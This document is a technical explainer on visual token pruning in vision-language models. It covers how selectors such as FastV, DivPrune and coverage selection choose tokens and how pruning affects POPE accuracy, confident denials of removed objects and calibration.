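# What vision-language models say about image regions removed by token pruning

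## How token pruning works and how a model can respond to what is missing

A vision-language model is a language model that takes pictures as well as text, so it can answer questions about a photo, describe a scene or read a label. An image encoder first turns the picture into a list of vectors, much as a tokenizer turns a sentence into word pieces. Each vector is a visual token and represents one patch of the image, or a few merged patches. An image usually yields many more visual tokens than the question has words, so processing them takes most of the computation. Visual token pruning reduces this computation by removing some of the visual tokens, often most of them, before or inside the language model.

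Papers that propose a pruning method mostly report how much accuracy the model keeps. Accuracy alone does not show how the model will respond when asked about a part of the picture that it no longer has. The model could say that it cannot tell, or it could answer as if nothing were missing. Someone reading a fluent description has no way to notice that it is based on a ninth of the image.

### From an image to visual tokens

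Much of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, an open model with versions of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, describe how it processes an image. The model pads the image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, divides the square into 24 rows of 24 patches and outputs one vector per patch. A two-layer network then maps each vector into the space the language model uses to represent words. Every image therefore becomes 576 visual tokens, regardless of how much detail it contains.

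In newer models, the number of tokens depends on the size of the image. InternVL-3.5 splits a large image into tiles, adds a thumbnail of the whole, and merges every 2-by-2 block of patches into one token, which gives 256 tokens per tile. Qwen2.5-VL merges patches in the same way but works at the image's own resolution. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL uses about 360 tokens for an ordinary photo from a common test set.

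A short question with its surrounding prompt takes about 60 tokens, so on LLaVA-1.5 some nine tenths of the language model's input is image. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, estimate the number of operations in one layer as

$$4nd^2 + 2n^2d + 2ndm,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the length of each token's vector and $m$ the width of the layer's feed-forward part. The middle term comes from attention and grows with the square of $n$, and papers often give it as the reason for pruning. With the dimensions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and one image, though, it makes up only about 3 percent of the sum. The saving is therefore close to proportional: take away half the tokens and roughly half the work goes too.

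How much time pruning saves the user depends on the setting. Tan and colleagues timed LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 questions in batches of 32. The unpruned model took 477 seconds. With 64 visual tokens it took 130 seconds, and the time didn't fall further because the image encoder still has to process the full picture. The gain was small when questions arrived one at a time, and some selectors took longer to choose tokens than the pruning saved.

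### Choosing which tokens to keep

The selector is the rule that decides which visual tokens to keep, and the budget is the number or share of tokens it keeps. Common budgets for LLaVA-1.5 are 64, 128 and 192 tokens. Most selectors work without retraining the model, and most belong to one of two families.

Attention-ranked selectors keep the tokens that receive the most attention. In each transformer layer, attention scores set how much information each token takes from every other token. FastV, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses these scores inside the language model. The first $K$ layers process the full sequence. FastV then ranks the visual tokens by the average attention each receives from the other tokens at layer $K$ and drops the lowest $R$ percent, so all later layers process a shorter sequence. With $K=2$ and $R=50$, this cuts the computation of LLaVA-1.5 by about 45 percent.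 Tan and colleagues' implementation instead ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the last prompt token alone, so results for "FastV" in different papers do not always refer to the same rule.

FastV is motivated by the low attention that visual tokens receive in LLaVA-1.5. Beyond the second layer, an average visual token receives 0.21 percent of the attention that goes to an average token of the system prompt, the fixed text at the start of the input. Chen and colleagues infer that the visual tokens contribute little from there on. Their control experiment suggests that the attention ranking matters little when many tokens are kept. On a retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B, dropping a random half of the visual tokens gave 78.2 percent on A-OKVQA, a question-answering test, against 78.4 percent for the attention ranking. Half of the tokens are redundant for such questions, but the choice of tokens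 matters when few are kept.

VisionZip also selects image tokens by attention, before they reach the language model. It ranks them by the attention they receive from the class token, an extra vector in the image encoder that summarises the whole picture. It then merges some of the unselected tokens into a few additional ones.

A known weakness of ranking tokens by attention is that the selected tokens can cluster in space and repeat each other, as *When Attention Collapses* (2026) describes. The paper found that in the deeper layers of LLaVA's image encoder, tokens with similar features also get similar attention scores. If one patch of a bright window ranks high, the patches around it probably do too.

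Diversity-based selectors try to avoid this repetition. DivPrune, by Alvar, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *DivPrune*, measures the distance between two tokens as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}.$$

The method from Alvar and colleagues looks for a set of tokens, of the permitted size, whose two closest members are as far apart as possible. It first keeps the token whose nearest neighbour is farthest away, then repeatedly adds the token farthest from its nearest already-kept token until the budget is full. This greedy search may not find the best possible set, but it does spread out the selection. Alvar and colleagues report noticeable gains over earlier methods when more than 80 percent of the tokens are removed.

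There are other ways to define a varied set. CDPruner uses a determinantal point process, which, as *Centering before Pruning* (2026) explains, favours sets whose vectors span a large volume. Coverage selection starts from the discarded tokens instead. For each of the $N$ original tokens it finds the most similar kept token, and it maximises the average of these similarities:

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\max_{s\in S}\cos(f_u,f_s),$$

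where $S$ is the kept set and $f_u$ the encoder's vector for token $u$. DivPrune pushes kept tokens apart and so tends to favour unusual patches. Coverage selection gives every discarded patch a close relative among the kept ones, as far as the budget allows.

The families differ in which tokens they keep. In *AgilePruner*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of 64 kept tokens, which is roughly the number of independent directions their vectors use. It was 21.8 for DivPrune and 14.0 for VisionZip. Baek and colleagues also point out that selecting for variety can keep an unimportant token because it is unlike the others, while removing an important one.

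A separate distinction cuts across the families, namely whether the selector uses the question.

| Selector | Ranking signal | Where it prunes | Uses the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | attention of the class token, plus merging | before the language model | no |
| FastV | attention at an early layer | inside the language model | yes |
| PDrop | attention, in three stages | inside the language model | yes |
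| DivPrune | largest minimum distance | before the language model | no |
| Coverage selection | similarity of all tokens to the kept ones | before the language model | no |
| CDPruner | diversity weighted by relevance to the question | before the language model | yes |

A selector that ignores the question keeps the same tokens whatever the user asks, so a small object is no more likely to survive when the question is about it. Using the question should help, and seems to for CDPruner, but it doesn't always. In Tan and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 64 tokens, FastV, which uses the question, lost every token of the object being asked about more often than DivPrune, which doesn't.

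### What removal leaves behind

Token pruning deletes tokens from the input sequence and from the cache of intermediate results that later tokens use, leaving no gap between the tokens that remain. By contrast, a black rectangle painted over part of a photo leaves a mark that the encoder turns into tokens, so the model can mention it. Pruning also differs from masking, which stops some tokens from using the masked ones but still lets others use them. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) draws this contrast with masking, explaining that after pruning, neither visual nor text tokens can use the removed tokens.

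Setting discarded tokens to zero instead of deleting them would not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues tried this as a shortcut for FastV, and the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B with 128 kept tokens fell from 77.8 percent to 50.1 percent on balanced yes/no questions, which is about chance. The zeroed positions still drew a large share of the attention. The model had been trained on complete sets of visual tokens and had never learned what a zeroed token means.

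Pruning can leave a faint trace in the position numbers of the remaining tokens. A token's position number affects how strongly other tokens attend to it. DivPrune renumbers the kept tokens consecutively, which removes any sign of a gap. FastV keeps the original numbers, so the sequence may jump from 41 to 97. *VPRune* (2026), which also keeps them, notes that such gaps exist only in the numbering, with no empty slots in between. Nothing in LLaVA-1.5's training would have taught it to treat a jump as a sign that something is missing.

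*Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (2025) attributed much of the loss in a pruned model's ability to locate objects to renumbering the remaining tokens. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, removed 77.8 percent of the visual tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B and asked it to locate objects from a description. The model scored 30.4 percent when the remaining tokens kept their original position numbers and 3.9 percent when they were renumbered. On a general perception test, the model did better with renumbering, because keeping the original numbers leaves large gaps that weaken the text tokens' attention to the image.

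A few methods give the model a summary of the tokens they discard. *Spectral Heat Flow for Conservative Token Condensation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds two tokens, one the average of the discarded tokens and the other the discarded token farthest from that average. This may preserve some content, but it does not label anything as missing.

Traces of a removed region can remain in the tokens that are kept, even without a placeholder for it. In each layer of the image encoder, every patch vector takes in information from all the others. *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) notes that LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder's penultimate layer. By then the patches have been through 23 layers of mixing.

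Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, measured how far the information identifying an object spreads across visual tokens. They chose images in which the model named a small object, but no longer named it after noise covered its pixels. This largely excluded cases where the model guessed the object from its surroundings. In the original images, they then replaced the object's visual tokens, about 13 per image, with an average vector. On LLaVA-1.5, this removed the object from only 33 percent of the descriptions that had named it. When they also replaced the ring of adjacent tokens, the figure rose to 72 percent. Replacing 40 random tokens removed it from 2 percent. The identifying information is therefore concentrated around the object but extends beyond its outline.

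Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran a similar test with larger objects and found a larger effect. When they replaced the object's tokens, the share of cases in which LLaVA-1.5-7B named the object fell from 58 to 19 percent, and InternVL-3.5-8B's share fell from 83 to 33 percent. When they also replaced a margin of two tokens on each side, the shares fell to 11 and 21 percent. Stray pixels at the object's edge are unlikely to explain this further drop, because they had already counted every patch with at least one pixel of the object as part of it.

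Traces of a removed region might also remain in tokens that store information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) showed that large image encoders use some patch tokens this way and drop the local content of those patches. These tokens tend to lie in areas with little detail, such as plain background, according to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). When Neo and colleagues replaced them, only 5 percent of the descriptions lost the object. But the object's own tokens were still in place during that test, so the storage tokens might still help when the object's tokens are gone.

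All of these experiments replaced tokens, whereas pruning deletes them, and they left most of the image intact. A selector that keeps 64 of 576 tokens usually discards many of the neighbouring tokens too, which presumably leaves much weaker traces of what was removed.

When a selector prunes inside the language model, information from the removed tokens can also survive in the text tokens, which absorb visual information over successive layers. *When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) uses this absorption to justify discarding visual tokens that have become superfluous. FastV prunes after only two layers, which is probably too early for the text tokens to have absorbed information about objects. Neo and colleagues found that blocking the direct path from an object's tokens to the last token of the prompt made no difference to LLaVA-1.5's answers in the first ten layers and did the most damage in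 the middle to late layers. This timing may also be part of why FastV is poor at protecting the object in question, because it ranks the tokens before the model has begun to retrieve information about that object.

### Four ways to respond

Suppose a photo shows a kitchen with a sink under the window, a stove, and a green kettle on the stove. A selector keeps 64 of the image's 576 tokens, none from the kettle. For any question about the kettle, the discarded tokens are removed evidence because they carried information needed to answer it.

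When asked for the colour of the kettle, the model might abstain by replying that it cannot tell from what it has received. This is the only possible response that alerts the user to the missing information.

If pruning has removed the tokens that show a kettle in a photo of a kitchen, the model might say no when asked whether there is a kettle. This is denial, and Tan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly responds this way in such cases. The answer is a definite claim that is false about the photo, although it is fairly consistent with the remaining tokens.

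If the user asks for a description, the model may describe the window, the sink and the stove without mentioning the kettle. Every sentence can be true, and the omission misleads only readers who assume the description is complete. Some readers would naturally assume this, such as a blind person who wants to know what is on the stove.

Finally, the model might confabulate, which means making a definite and plausible statement about the image that the kept tokens do not support. For example, it might answer "a saucepan" when asked what stands on the stove, or "silver" when asked about the kettle's colour. The saucepan is also an object hallucination, because the photo contains no saucepan. The photo does contain a kettle, so calling it silver is not an object hallucination, and a measure that only counts objects will miss the mistake.

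If the model correctly answers "green", it may have guessed, or a neighbouring token may have carried some information about the kettle. The answer is worded the same either way, so a correct answer does not prove that the kept tokens supported it. The kept tokens may also have held relevant information even if the model answers wrongly.

The form of the request also limits how a model can respond. A model answering a yes/no question can't omit the missing content, and it can't abstain either if the scoring accepts only "yes" and "no".

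### Measuring hallucination with POPE and CHAIR

Most of the evidence uses two measures of object hallucination, both older than the pruning debate. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of the questions are about objects in the image and half are about absent objects. The absent objects are chosen by three sampling rules: random, frequent in the dataset, and "adversarial", meaning that they often appear together with something in the image. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives the usual counts as 500 images with three positive and three negative questions per image under each rule, or 9,000 questions for each source of images.

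Call a "yes" about a present object a true positive (TP) and a "yes" about an absent one a false positive (FP). A "no" about an absent object is a true negative (TN), and a "no" about a present object a false negative (FN). Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

On POPE, a hallucination benchmark, object hallucination shows up as false positives and denial as false negatives, and accuracy counts both as errors. One early model in the tests of Li and colleagues, MultiModal-GPT, had a recall of 100 percent and an accuracy of 50 percent because it said yes to almost every question. A model that denied everything would reach the same accuracy with a recall of zero. A fall in POPE accuracy after pruning therefore does not by itself mean that the model hallucinates more.

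CHAIR works on descriptions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it by comparing the objects that a caption mentions with the objects that human annotators recorded for the image, in labels or in reference captions. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

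If a description of the kitchen mentions a sink, an oven, a chair and a microwave, and there is no microwave, its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is one in four. Omitting the kettle does not affect the score. A model can improve its CHAIR score by describing less, which matters for methods that prune to reduce hallucination. Careful papers therefore also report recall, the share of the recorded objects that the description mentions. Recall would not count the kettle either, because most of these tests use the COCO image collection, whose 80 object categories do not include kettles.

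CHAIR scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its captions grew by about 40 percent, and the share with a hallucinated object rose from 33 to 63 percent. Scores can differ just as much between papers. For the same unpruned LLaVA-1.5-7B, Baek and colleagues report a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of 13.9 percent, while Tan and colleagues report 24.7 percent, so only comparisons within a single set-up can show the effect of pruning.

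### Measuring confidence

A system that cannot rely on the model to abstain might still use the model's confidence. Confidence here means a probability calculated from the model's output, not a phrase such as "I am fairly sure". For a yes/no question, Tan and colleagues divide the probability of the chosen word by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "no" 0.72 and "yes" 0.08, its confidence in "no" is 0.9. For an open-ended answer, they use the probability of the whole generated text.

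Calibration is the agreement between confidence and how often the model is right. Of all answers with a confidence of 0.9, nine in ten should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

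with $n_b$ of the $n$ answers in bin $b$. Zero is ideal. If the model is right in only 70 of 100 answers that it gives with confidence 0.9, that bin has a gap of 0.2.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 87 percent of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.87 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model in the example scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, while a model that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one scores 1. On POPE, the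 unpruned LLaVA-1.5-7B has an accuracy of 87.0 percent, an ECE of 0.040 and an AUROC of 0.801.

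## Yes/no questions about objects whose tokens were removed

POPE is convenient for testing what a model says about a removed object because its photos come from COCO, where human annotators have outlined most of the objects. Tan and colleagues laid these outlines, called masks, over the grid of visual tokens and recorded which tokens each selector kept. For each question about an object present in the photo, they could then calculate what share of the object's area survived pruning. Of the 4,500 such questions, 4,053 have a mask.

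In one photo, a bus fills much of the frame. Keeping the 64 tokens with the most class-token attention left 3 percent of the bus's area, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered that there was no bus, with a confidence of 0.96. Coverage selection also kept 64 tokens but spread them over the image. This left 12 percent of the bus, and the model answered correctly. The few patches left in the first case were apparently too little for the model to recognise the bus.

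Tan and colleagues compared nine selectors: FastV, VisionZip, PDrop, DivPrune, CDPruner, coverage selection, CLS attention, SCOPE and random choice. CLS attention ranks tokens as VisionZip does but merges none. SCOPE multiplies each token's gain in coverage by its class-token attention. The measurements of surviving area exclude VisionZip, because it blends tokens together, and PDrop, because it keeps a different set at each of its three stages.

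### What the model answers when nothing of the object is left

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 4,053 questions with each of seven selectors at two budgets (64 and 128 tokens), for a total of 56,742 answers. In 4,557 of these (about 8 percent), the object had lost all of its tokens. The model answered 17 percent of those correctly, compared with 59 percent for the unpruned model on the same questions. The object was in the photo in every case, so the model's wrong answers were all denials that it was there.

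The figure without pruning is also low, at 59 percent. Small objects cover few patches, so a selector can easily miss them, and they are presumably hard to detect even with all 576 tokens. Pruning therefore accounts for the 42-point drop from 59 to 17 percent, not the full gap between 17 and 100.

Mean confidence on these questions barely changed, from 0.80 before pruning to 0.82 after. With FastV, it was higher when the object had lost all its tokens (0.91) than when it had kept some (0.87). Across the seven selectors, mean confidence was 0.85 for wrong answers about objects that had lost all their tokens and 0.77 for other wrong answers about objects in the image. So the model is more confident when it denies a removed object than when it makes an ordinary mistake. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the model having no sign that tokens are missing. To the model, a street scene without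 the bus's tokens is much like a street scene without a bus, and "no" is usually the right answer to a question about a bus in such a scene.

Complete removal of the object accounts for a good part of the accuracy lost to pruning, but not all of it. With FastV and 64 tokens, accuracy over all 9,000 questions fell from 87.0 to 71.1 percent, a net loss of about 1,430 correct answers. FastV had removed the whole object in 1,260 questions. The unpruned model got 68.1 percent of those right and the pruned model 5.0 percent, a loss of about 800 correct answers, or a little over half of the total loss. For CLS attention, the same calculation attributes about 225 of 585 lost answers to complete removal. Much of the remainder probably comes from cases like the bus, where part of the object remains, because accuracy falls steadily as less of the object is left.

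### Putting the object's tokens back

These figures alone don't prove that the missing tokens cause the denials. Objects that lose all their tokens could just be obscure, or a selector could do badly on certain photos for some other reason. Tan and colleagues therefore edited the sets of kept tokens and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B the same questions again.

They took the questions about objects whose tokens had been removed when FastV or CLS attention kept 64 tokens. For each question, they replaced up to eight randomly chosen kept tokens with the tokens covering the largest parts of the object, so the total stayed at 64. For FastV, they made the swap at the second layer, where it prunes. As a control, they replaced the same kept tokens with discarded tokens from outside the object.

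| Starting set of 64 tokens | Questions | Correct before | Correct after the edit | Correct in the control | Unpruned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV, object tokens added | 1,260 | 5.0% | 64.6% | 5.2% | 68.1% |
| CLS attention, object tokens added | 504 | 12.5% | 61.7% | 13.3% | 57.1% |
| Coverage selection, object tokens taken out | 3,567 | 83.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | – |

Adding back eight tokens, about 1.4 percent of the image, recovered nearly all of the loss caused by FastV's pruning. Adding back eight other discarded tokens, as a control, recovered almost nothing. For FastV, the difference between the two was 59.4 points (95 percent interval 54.8 to 64.1).

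The last row of the table gives the results of the reverse experiment, which used questions that coverage selection had mostly left answerable and replaced every kept token of the object with one from elsewhere. About half of all the answers changed to denials, but mean confidence fell only from 0.87 to 0.78.

With CLS attention, the edited set did slightly better than the full image, possibly because the object fills an eighth of what the model receives and less of its surroundings competes for attention. But the experiment covers only questions whose right answer is "yes", so it doesn't show whether a set with so many tokens of one object would also make the model say "yes" too readily.

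For the 33 percent of answers that stayed correct without any object tokens, the model may have guessed from the scene, or neighbouring tokens may have carried enough information about the object. Accuracy on vanished objects was between 23 and 44 percent with random and diversity-based selectors, compared with 5 percent with FastV. Those selectors spread the kept tokens more widely, so they are more likely to keep one next to the object. This would fit the second explanation, but the comparison is loose because each selector loses different objects.

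*SparseVLM* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) provides similar evidence. Its token selector condenses some of the discarded tokens into a few summary tokens and passes those to the model. On POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, this step raised the score from 72.8 to 77.5 at 64 tokens, but only from 85.2 to 85.3 at 192 tokens, where less had been discarded.

### Why FastV loses objects so often

With 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5-7B, FastV removed the queried object completely in 31 percent of the questions, CLS attention in 12 percent, and the coverage- and diversity-based selectors in 1 to 7 percent. CDPruner had the lowest rate at 1.3 percent, about one twenty-fourth of FastV's. This difference isn't explained by how well the kept tokens represent the whole image on average, since both selectors score 0.70 on the coverage measure $C(S)$, the average similarity of every token to its closest kept token.

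Both selectors also use the question. CDPruner scores each token's relevance to the question directly, while FastV relies on attention at the second layer, which depends heavily on the token's position. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured this dependence on 1,000 image–text pairs with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model reads an image row by row from the top, and the question comes after the last row. The model's position encoding weakens attention with distance, so the question's tokens attend most to the bottom of the image. That area may contain only padding when a landscape photo has been padded to a square.

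Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the region that received the most attention was also the most useful. They kept only one quarter of the token sequence at a time and averaged the scores on four tests, including POPE. When they pruned at an early layer, tokens from the middle of the image gave the best results, even though later tokens had received more attention. The gap shrank when they pruned after about the tenth layer, but pruning that late saves much less computation.

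Correcting for position helped, but the ranking still did worse than random choice on POPE. The attention was spread too evenly to single out important tokens. In the image encoder, the top 20 percent of tokens received about 80 percent of the class token's attention, which separates tokens more clearly but favours the foreground. On POPE with 64 tokens, ranking by encoder attention gained 1.5 points over random choice, and giving some of the 64 places to dissimilar tokens gained another 3.6. Baek and colleagues likewise found that selectors that keep more varied tokens do better on POPE, as one would expect when the questions can be about any object in the photo, including those in the background.

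### Calibration depends on the selector

The table gives Tan and colleagues' POPE results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 64 tokens. The last column is the share of answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 that were wrong.

| Selector | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Wrong at confidence ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 87.0% | 0.040 | 0.801 | 5.7% |
| FastV | 71.1% | 0.214 | 0.674 | 23.7% |
| PDrop | 69.1% | 0.173 | 0.735 | 16.6% |
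| CLS attention | 80.5% | 0.090 | 0.764 | 9.7% |
| VisionZip | 80.7% | 0.075 | 0.776 | 8.8% |
| Random | 79.5% | 0.071 | 0.773 | 8.1% |
| Coverage selection | 85.1% | 0.025 | 0.810 | 4.6% |
| SCOPE | 85.4% | 0.032 | 0.815 | 4.9% |
| DivPrune | 86.6% | 0.009 | 0.812 | 3.7% |
| CDPruner | 88.0% | 0.007 | 0.819 | 3.4% |

FastV and PDrop did worse than picking tokens at random. With FastV, nearly one in four of the model's most confident answers was wrong. The four coverage- and diversity-based selectors kept most of the unpruned model's accuracy and had a lower calibration error. The unpruned model was slightly overconfident, and these selectors lowered its confidence more on answers that stayed wrong (by 0.03 to 0.07) than on answers that stayed right (by 0.02 to 0.03). FastV instead raised confidence by 0.10 on answers that stayed wrong.

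Low accuracy doesn't fully explain poor calibration. FastV with 192 tokens reached 81.4 percent accuracy, somewhat more than random selection with 64 tokens, but its ECE was higher (0.109 against 0.071) and its AUROC was lower (0.729 against 0.773). FastV's mistakes are therefore harder to detect from its confidence, even though the two methods are about equally accurate in these settings.

These gains over the unpruned model did not carry over to GQA, a set of 12,578 open-ended questions about photos, such as what colour something is. For GQA, Tan and colleagues used the probability of the whole answer as the confidence. The unpruned LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 62.0 percent correctly with an ECE of 0.053. With 64 tokens, every selector made calibration worse. As on POPE, the coverage- and diversity-based selectors were better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.060 to 0.071, than the attention-ranked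 ones, with 0.087 to 0.115. Every selector also lowered the AUROC, from 0.801 to at most 0.785. The experiment had no masks for GQA, so attributing these errors to removed evidence as well would be an extrapolation from POPE.

ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with pictures, can hide the damage from token pruning. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 63.8 percent without pruning and stayed within 1.4 points of that with every selector and budget. But it scores 58.9 percent with no image at all, so removing visual tokens can do little to lower its score.

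### Larger and newer models

Tan and colleagues repeated the POPE experiment on LLaVA-1.5-13B and three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The figures below are for runs that kept 11 percent of the visual tokens, which is 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5 and about 40 for a typical POPE photo on Qwen2.5-VL.

| Model | Accuracy: unpruned / coverage / FastV | ECE: unpruned / coverage / FastV |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.0 / 85.1 / 71.1% | 0.040 / 0.025 / 0.214 |
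| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.1 / 84.9 / 76.3% | 0.032 / 0.036 / 0.164 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 87.9 / 83.7 / 79.5% | 0.067 / 0.086 / 0.149 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.8 / 84.3 / 77.3% | 0.082 / 0.097 / 0.185 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 86.8 / 81.8 / 64.8% | 0.085 / 0.134 / 0.265 |

Larger model size did not prevent errors about removed objects. The largest model, at 32B, did worst with FastV, which removed the queried object completely in 52 percent of its questions about present objects, compared with 18 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When FastV removed the object completely, the 32B model was right 18 percent of the time and the 7B model 5 percent. Mean confidence on these questions was 0.84 for the 32B model and 0.93 for the 7B model, the same as when the object kept some tokens.

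Coverage selection also preserves accuracy and calibration less well on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA-1.5. It lowered the 32B model's accuracy by five points and raised its ECE by about half. One reason may be that Qwen2.5-VL has already merged every four patches into one token, which leaves less repetition to discard. At the milder budget of 22 percent, coverage selection and DivPrune raised the ECE by at most 0.024 on any of the models.

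### What temperature scaling cannot repair

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It divides the scores behind the model's probabilities by a constant, the temperature, chosen using questions with known answers. With a temperature of 2, the model's 0.96 probability that the bus is absent becomes 0.83, and a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75. All the probabilities move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same.

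Tan and colleagues fitted temperatures on half of the POPE images and tested them on the other half, again with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 64 tokens. A temperature fitted to the unpruned model did not transfer to the pruned models. It left FastV with an ECE of 0.178 and raised the ECE of DivPrune and CDPruner from below 0.01 to about 0.04. Anyone who adds pruning to an already calibrated system would have this problem. Fitting a separate temperature to each pruned model brought every ECE to 0.07 or less.

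Scaling left the AUROC for FastV at 0.674, because AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. The average confidence is about right after scaling, but a confident denial of a removed object still ranks above many correct answers, so no threshold can catch the denials without also rejecting many correct answers.

Tan and colleagues did improve the ranking with a different correction, a fitted logistic model that uses both the confidence and whether the answer was "yes" or "no". FastV's AUROC rose to 0.832, and every other selector reached at least 0.81. The pruned models' errors on POPE are mostly wrong "no" answers, so the correction works by slightly lowering the confidence in each "no". It depends on the yes/no format, because an open-ended answer has no single word that marks it as suspect.

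### Reading a POPE score after pruning

POPE counts denials as errors too, yet many papers present a lower score after pruning as more hallucination. The score they print is often F1, which Li and colleagues chose as the main measure when they introduced the test. F1 combines precision and recall, and in terms of the four counts it is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

On 100 questions, 50 about present objects and 50 about absent ones, a model that always answers "no" has no true positives, no false positives and 50 false negatives. Its F1 is $0/(0+0+50)=0$, the lowest possible score, although its object hallucination rate is also zero because it never answers "yes" about an absent object. A model that always answers "yes" hallucinates an object in all 50 questions about absent objects, but its F1 is $100/(100+50+0)$, or 66.7 percent.

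Less extreme cases behave the same way.

| Hypothetical model | "Yes" to 50 present objects | "Yes" to 50 absent objects | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 3 | 87% | 86.0% |
| Denies more | 25 | 1 | 74% | 65.8% |
| Invents more | 40 | 16 | 74% | 75.5% |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Always "yes" | 50 | 50 | 50% | 66.7% |

The starting point is close to the real unpruned LLaVA-1.5-7B, for which published results give an accuracy of 87.0 percent and an F1 of 85.9 percent. The next two models have the same accuracy, though one hallucinates a third as often as the starting point and the other about five times as often. Their F1 scores differ, but reading F1 as a hallucination score would be misleading, because the model that hallucinates less scores ten points lower. The share of "yes" answers, which Li and colleagues also reported, would show directly that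 one model denies more objects and the other invents more. It is 43 percent at the starting point, 26 percent for the model that denies more and 56 percent for the one that invents more.

### Published scores for FastV

FastV's published POPE scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B differ so much that they hardly seem to describe the same method.

| Source | Unpruned | 192 tokens | 128 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
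| Zhang, Fan and colleagues | 85.9 | 64.8 | 53.4 | 38.2 |
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | 85.9 | – | 59.6 | 48.0 |
| Tan and colleagues, accuracy | 87.0 | 81.4 | 77.8 | 71.1 |
| Tan and colleagues, converted to F1 | about 86 | about 78 | about 73 | about 61 |

Zhang, Fan and colleagues label their figures as accuracy, but a score of 38.2 can hardly be accuracy on a balanced yes/no test, where always giving the same answer earns 50. The score makes sense as F1. If it is F1, the model must have denied more than half of the present objects however it answered the other questions, and about three quarters of them if it rarely said "yes" about absent objects. The lowest scores in the literature are therefore evidence that models denied most of the objects that were present.

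The last row of the table converts Tan and colleagues' accuracies to F1, assuming that the pruned model answers "yes" for 2 to 5 percent of absent objects. The unpruned model's rate, calculated from its accuracy and F1, is about 5 percent. The conversion closes much of the gap to the other two papers but leaves 13 to 23 points. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, there is almost no gap. *TokenCarve* (2025) reports 78.0 for FastV at 128 tokens and 69.2 at 64, while Tan and colleagues' accuracies of 81.5 and 76.3 percent correspond to an F1 of about 78 and 70.

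Differences in the code probably explain the rest. Tan and colleagues found that one error, setting the discarded tokens to zero instead of deleting them, is enough to bring LLaVA-1.5-7B down to chance with 128 tokens kept. The zeroed tokens still receive attention because each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score. A zeroed token has a score of 0, and $e^0=1$, whereas deleting a token is equivalent to giving it a score of minus infinity and therefore a weight of zero. With 128 tokens kept, 448 zeroed positions each take some attention in every later layer and contribute nothing. It is unknown whether this error affected any published FastV score, but a result near chance at 128 tokens is a good reason to check the code before concluding anything about the model.

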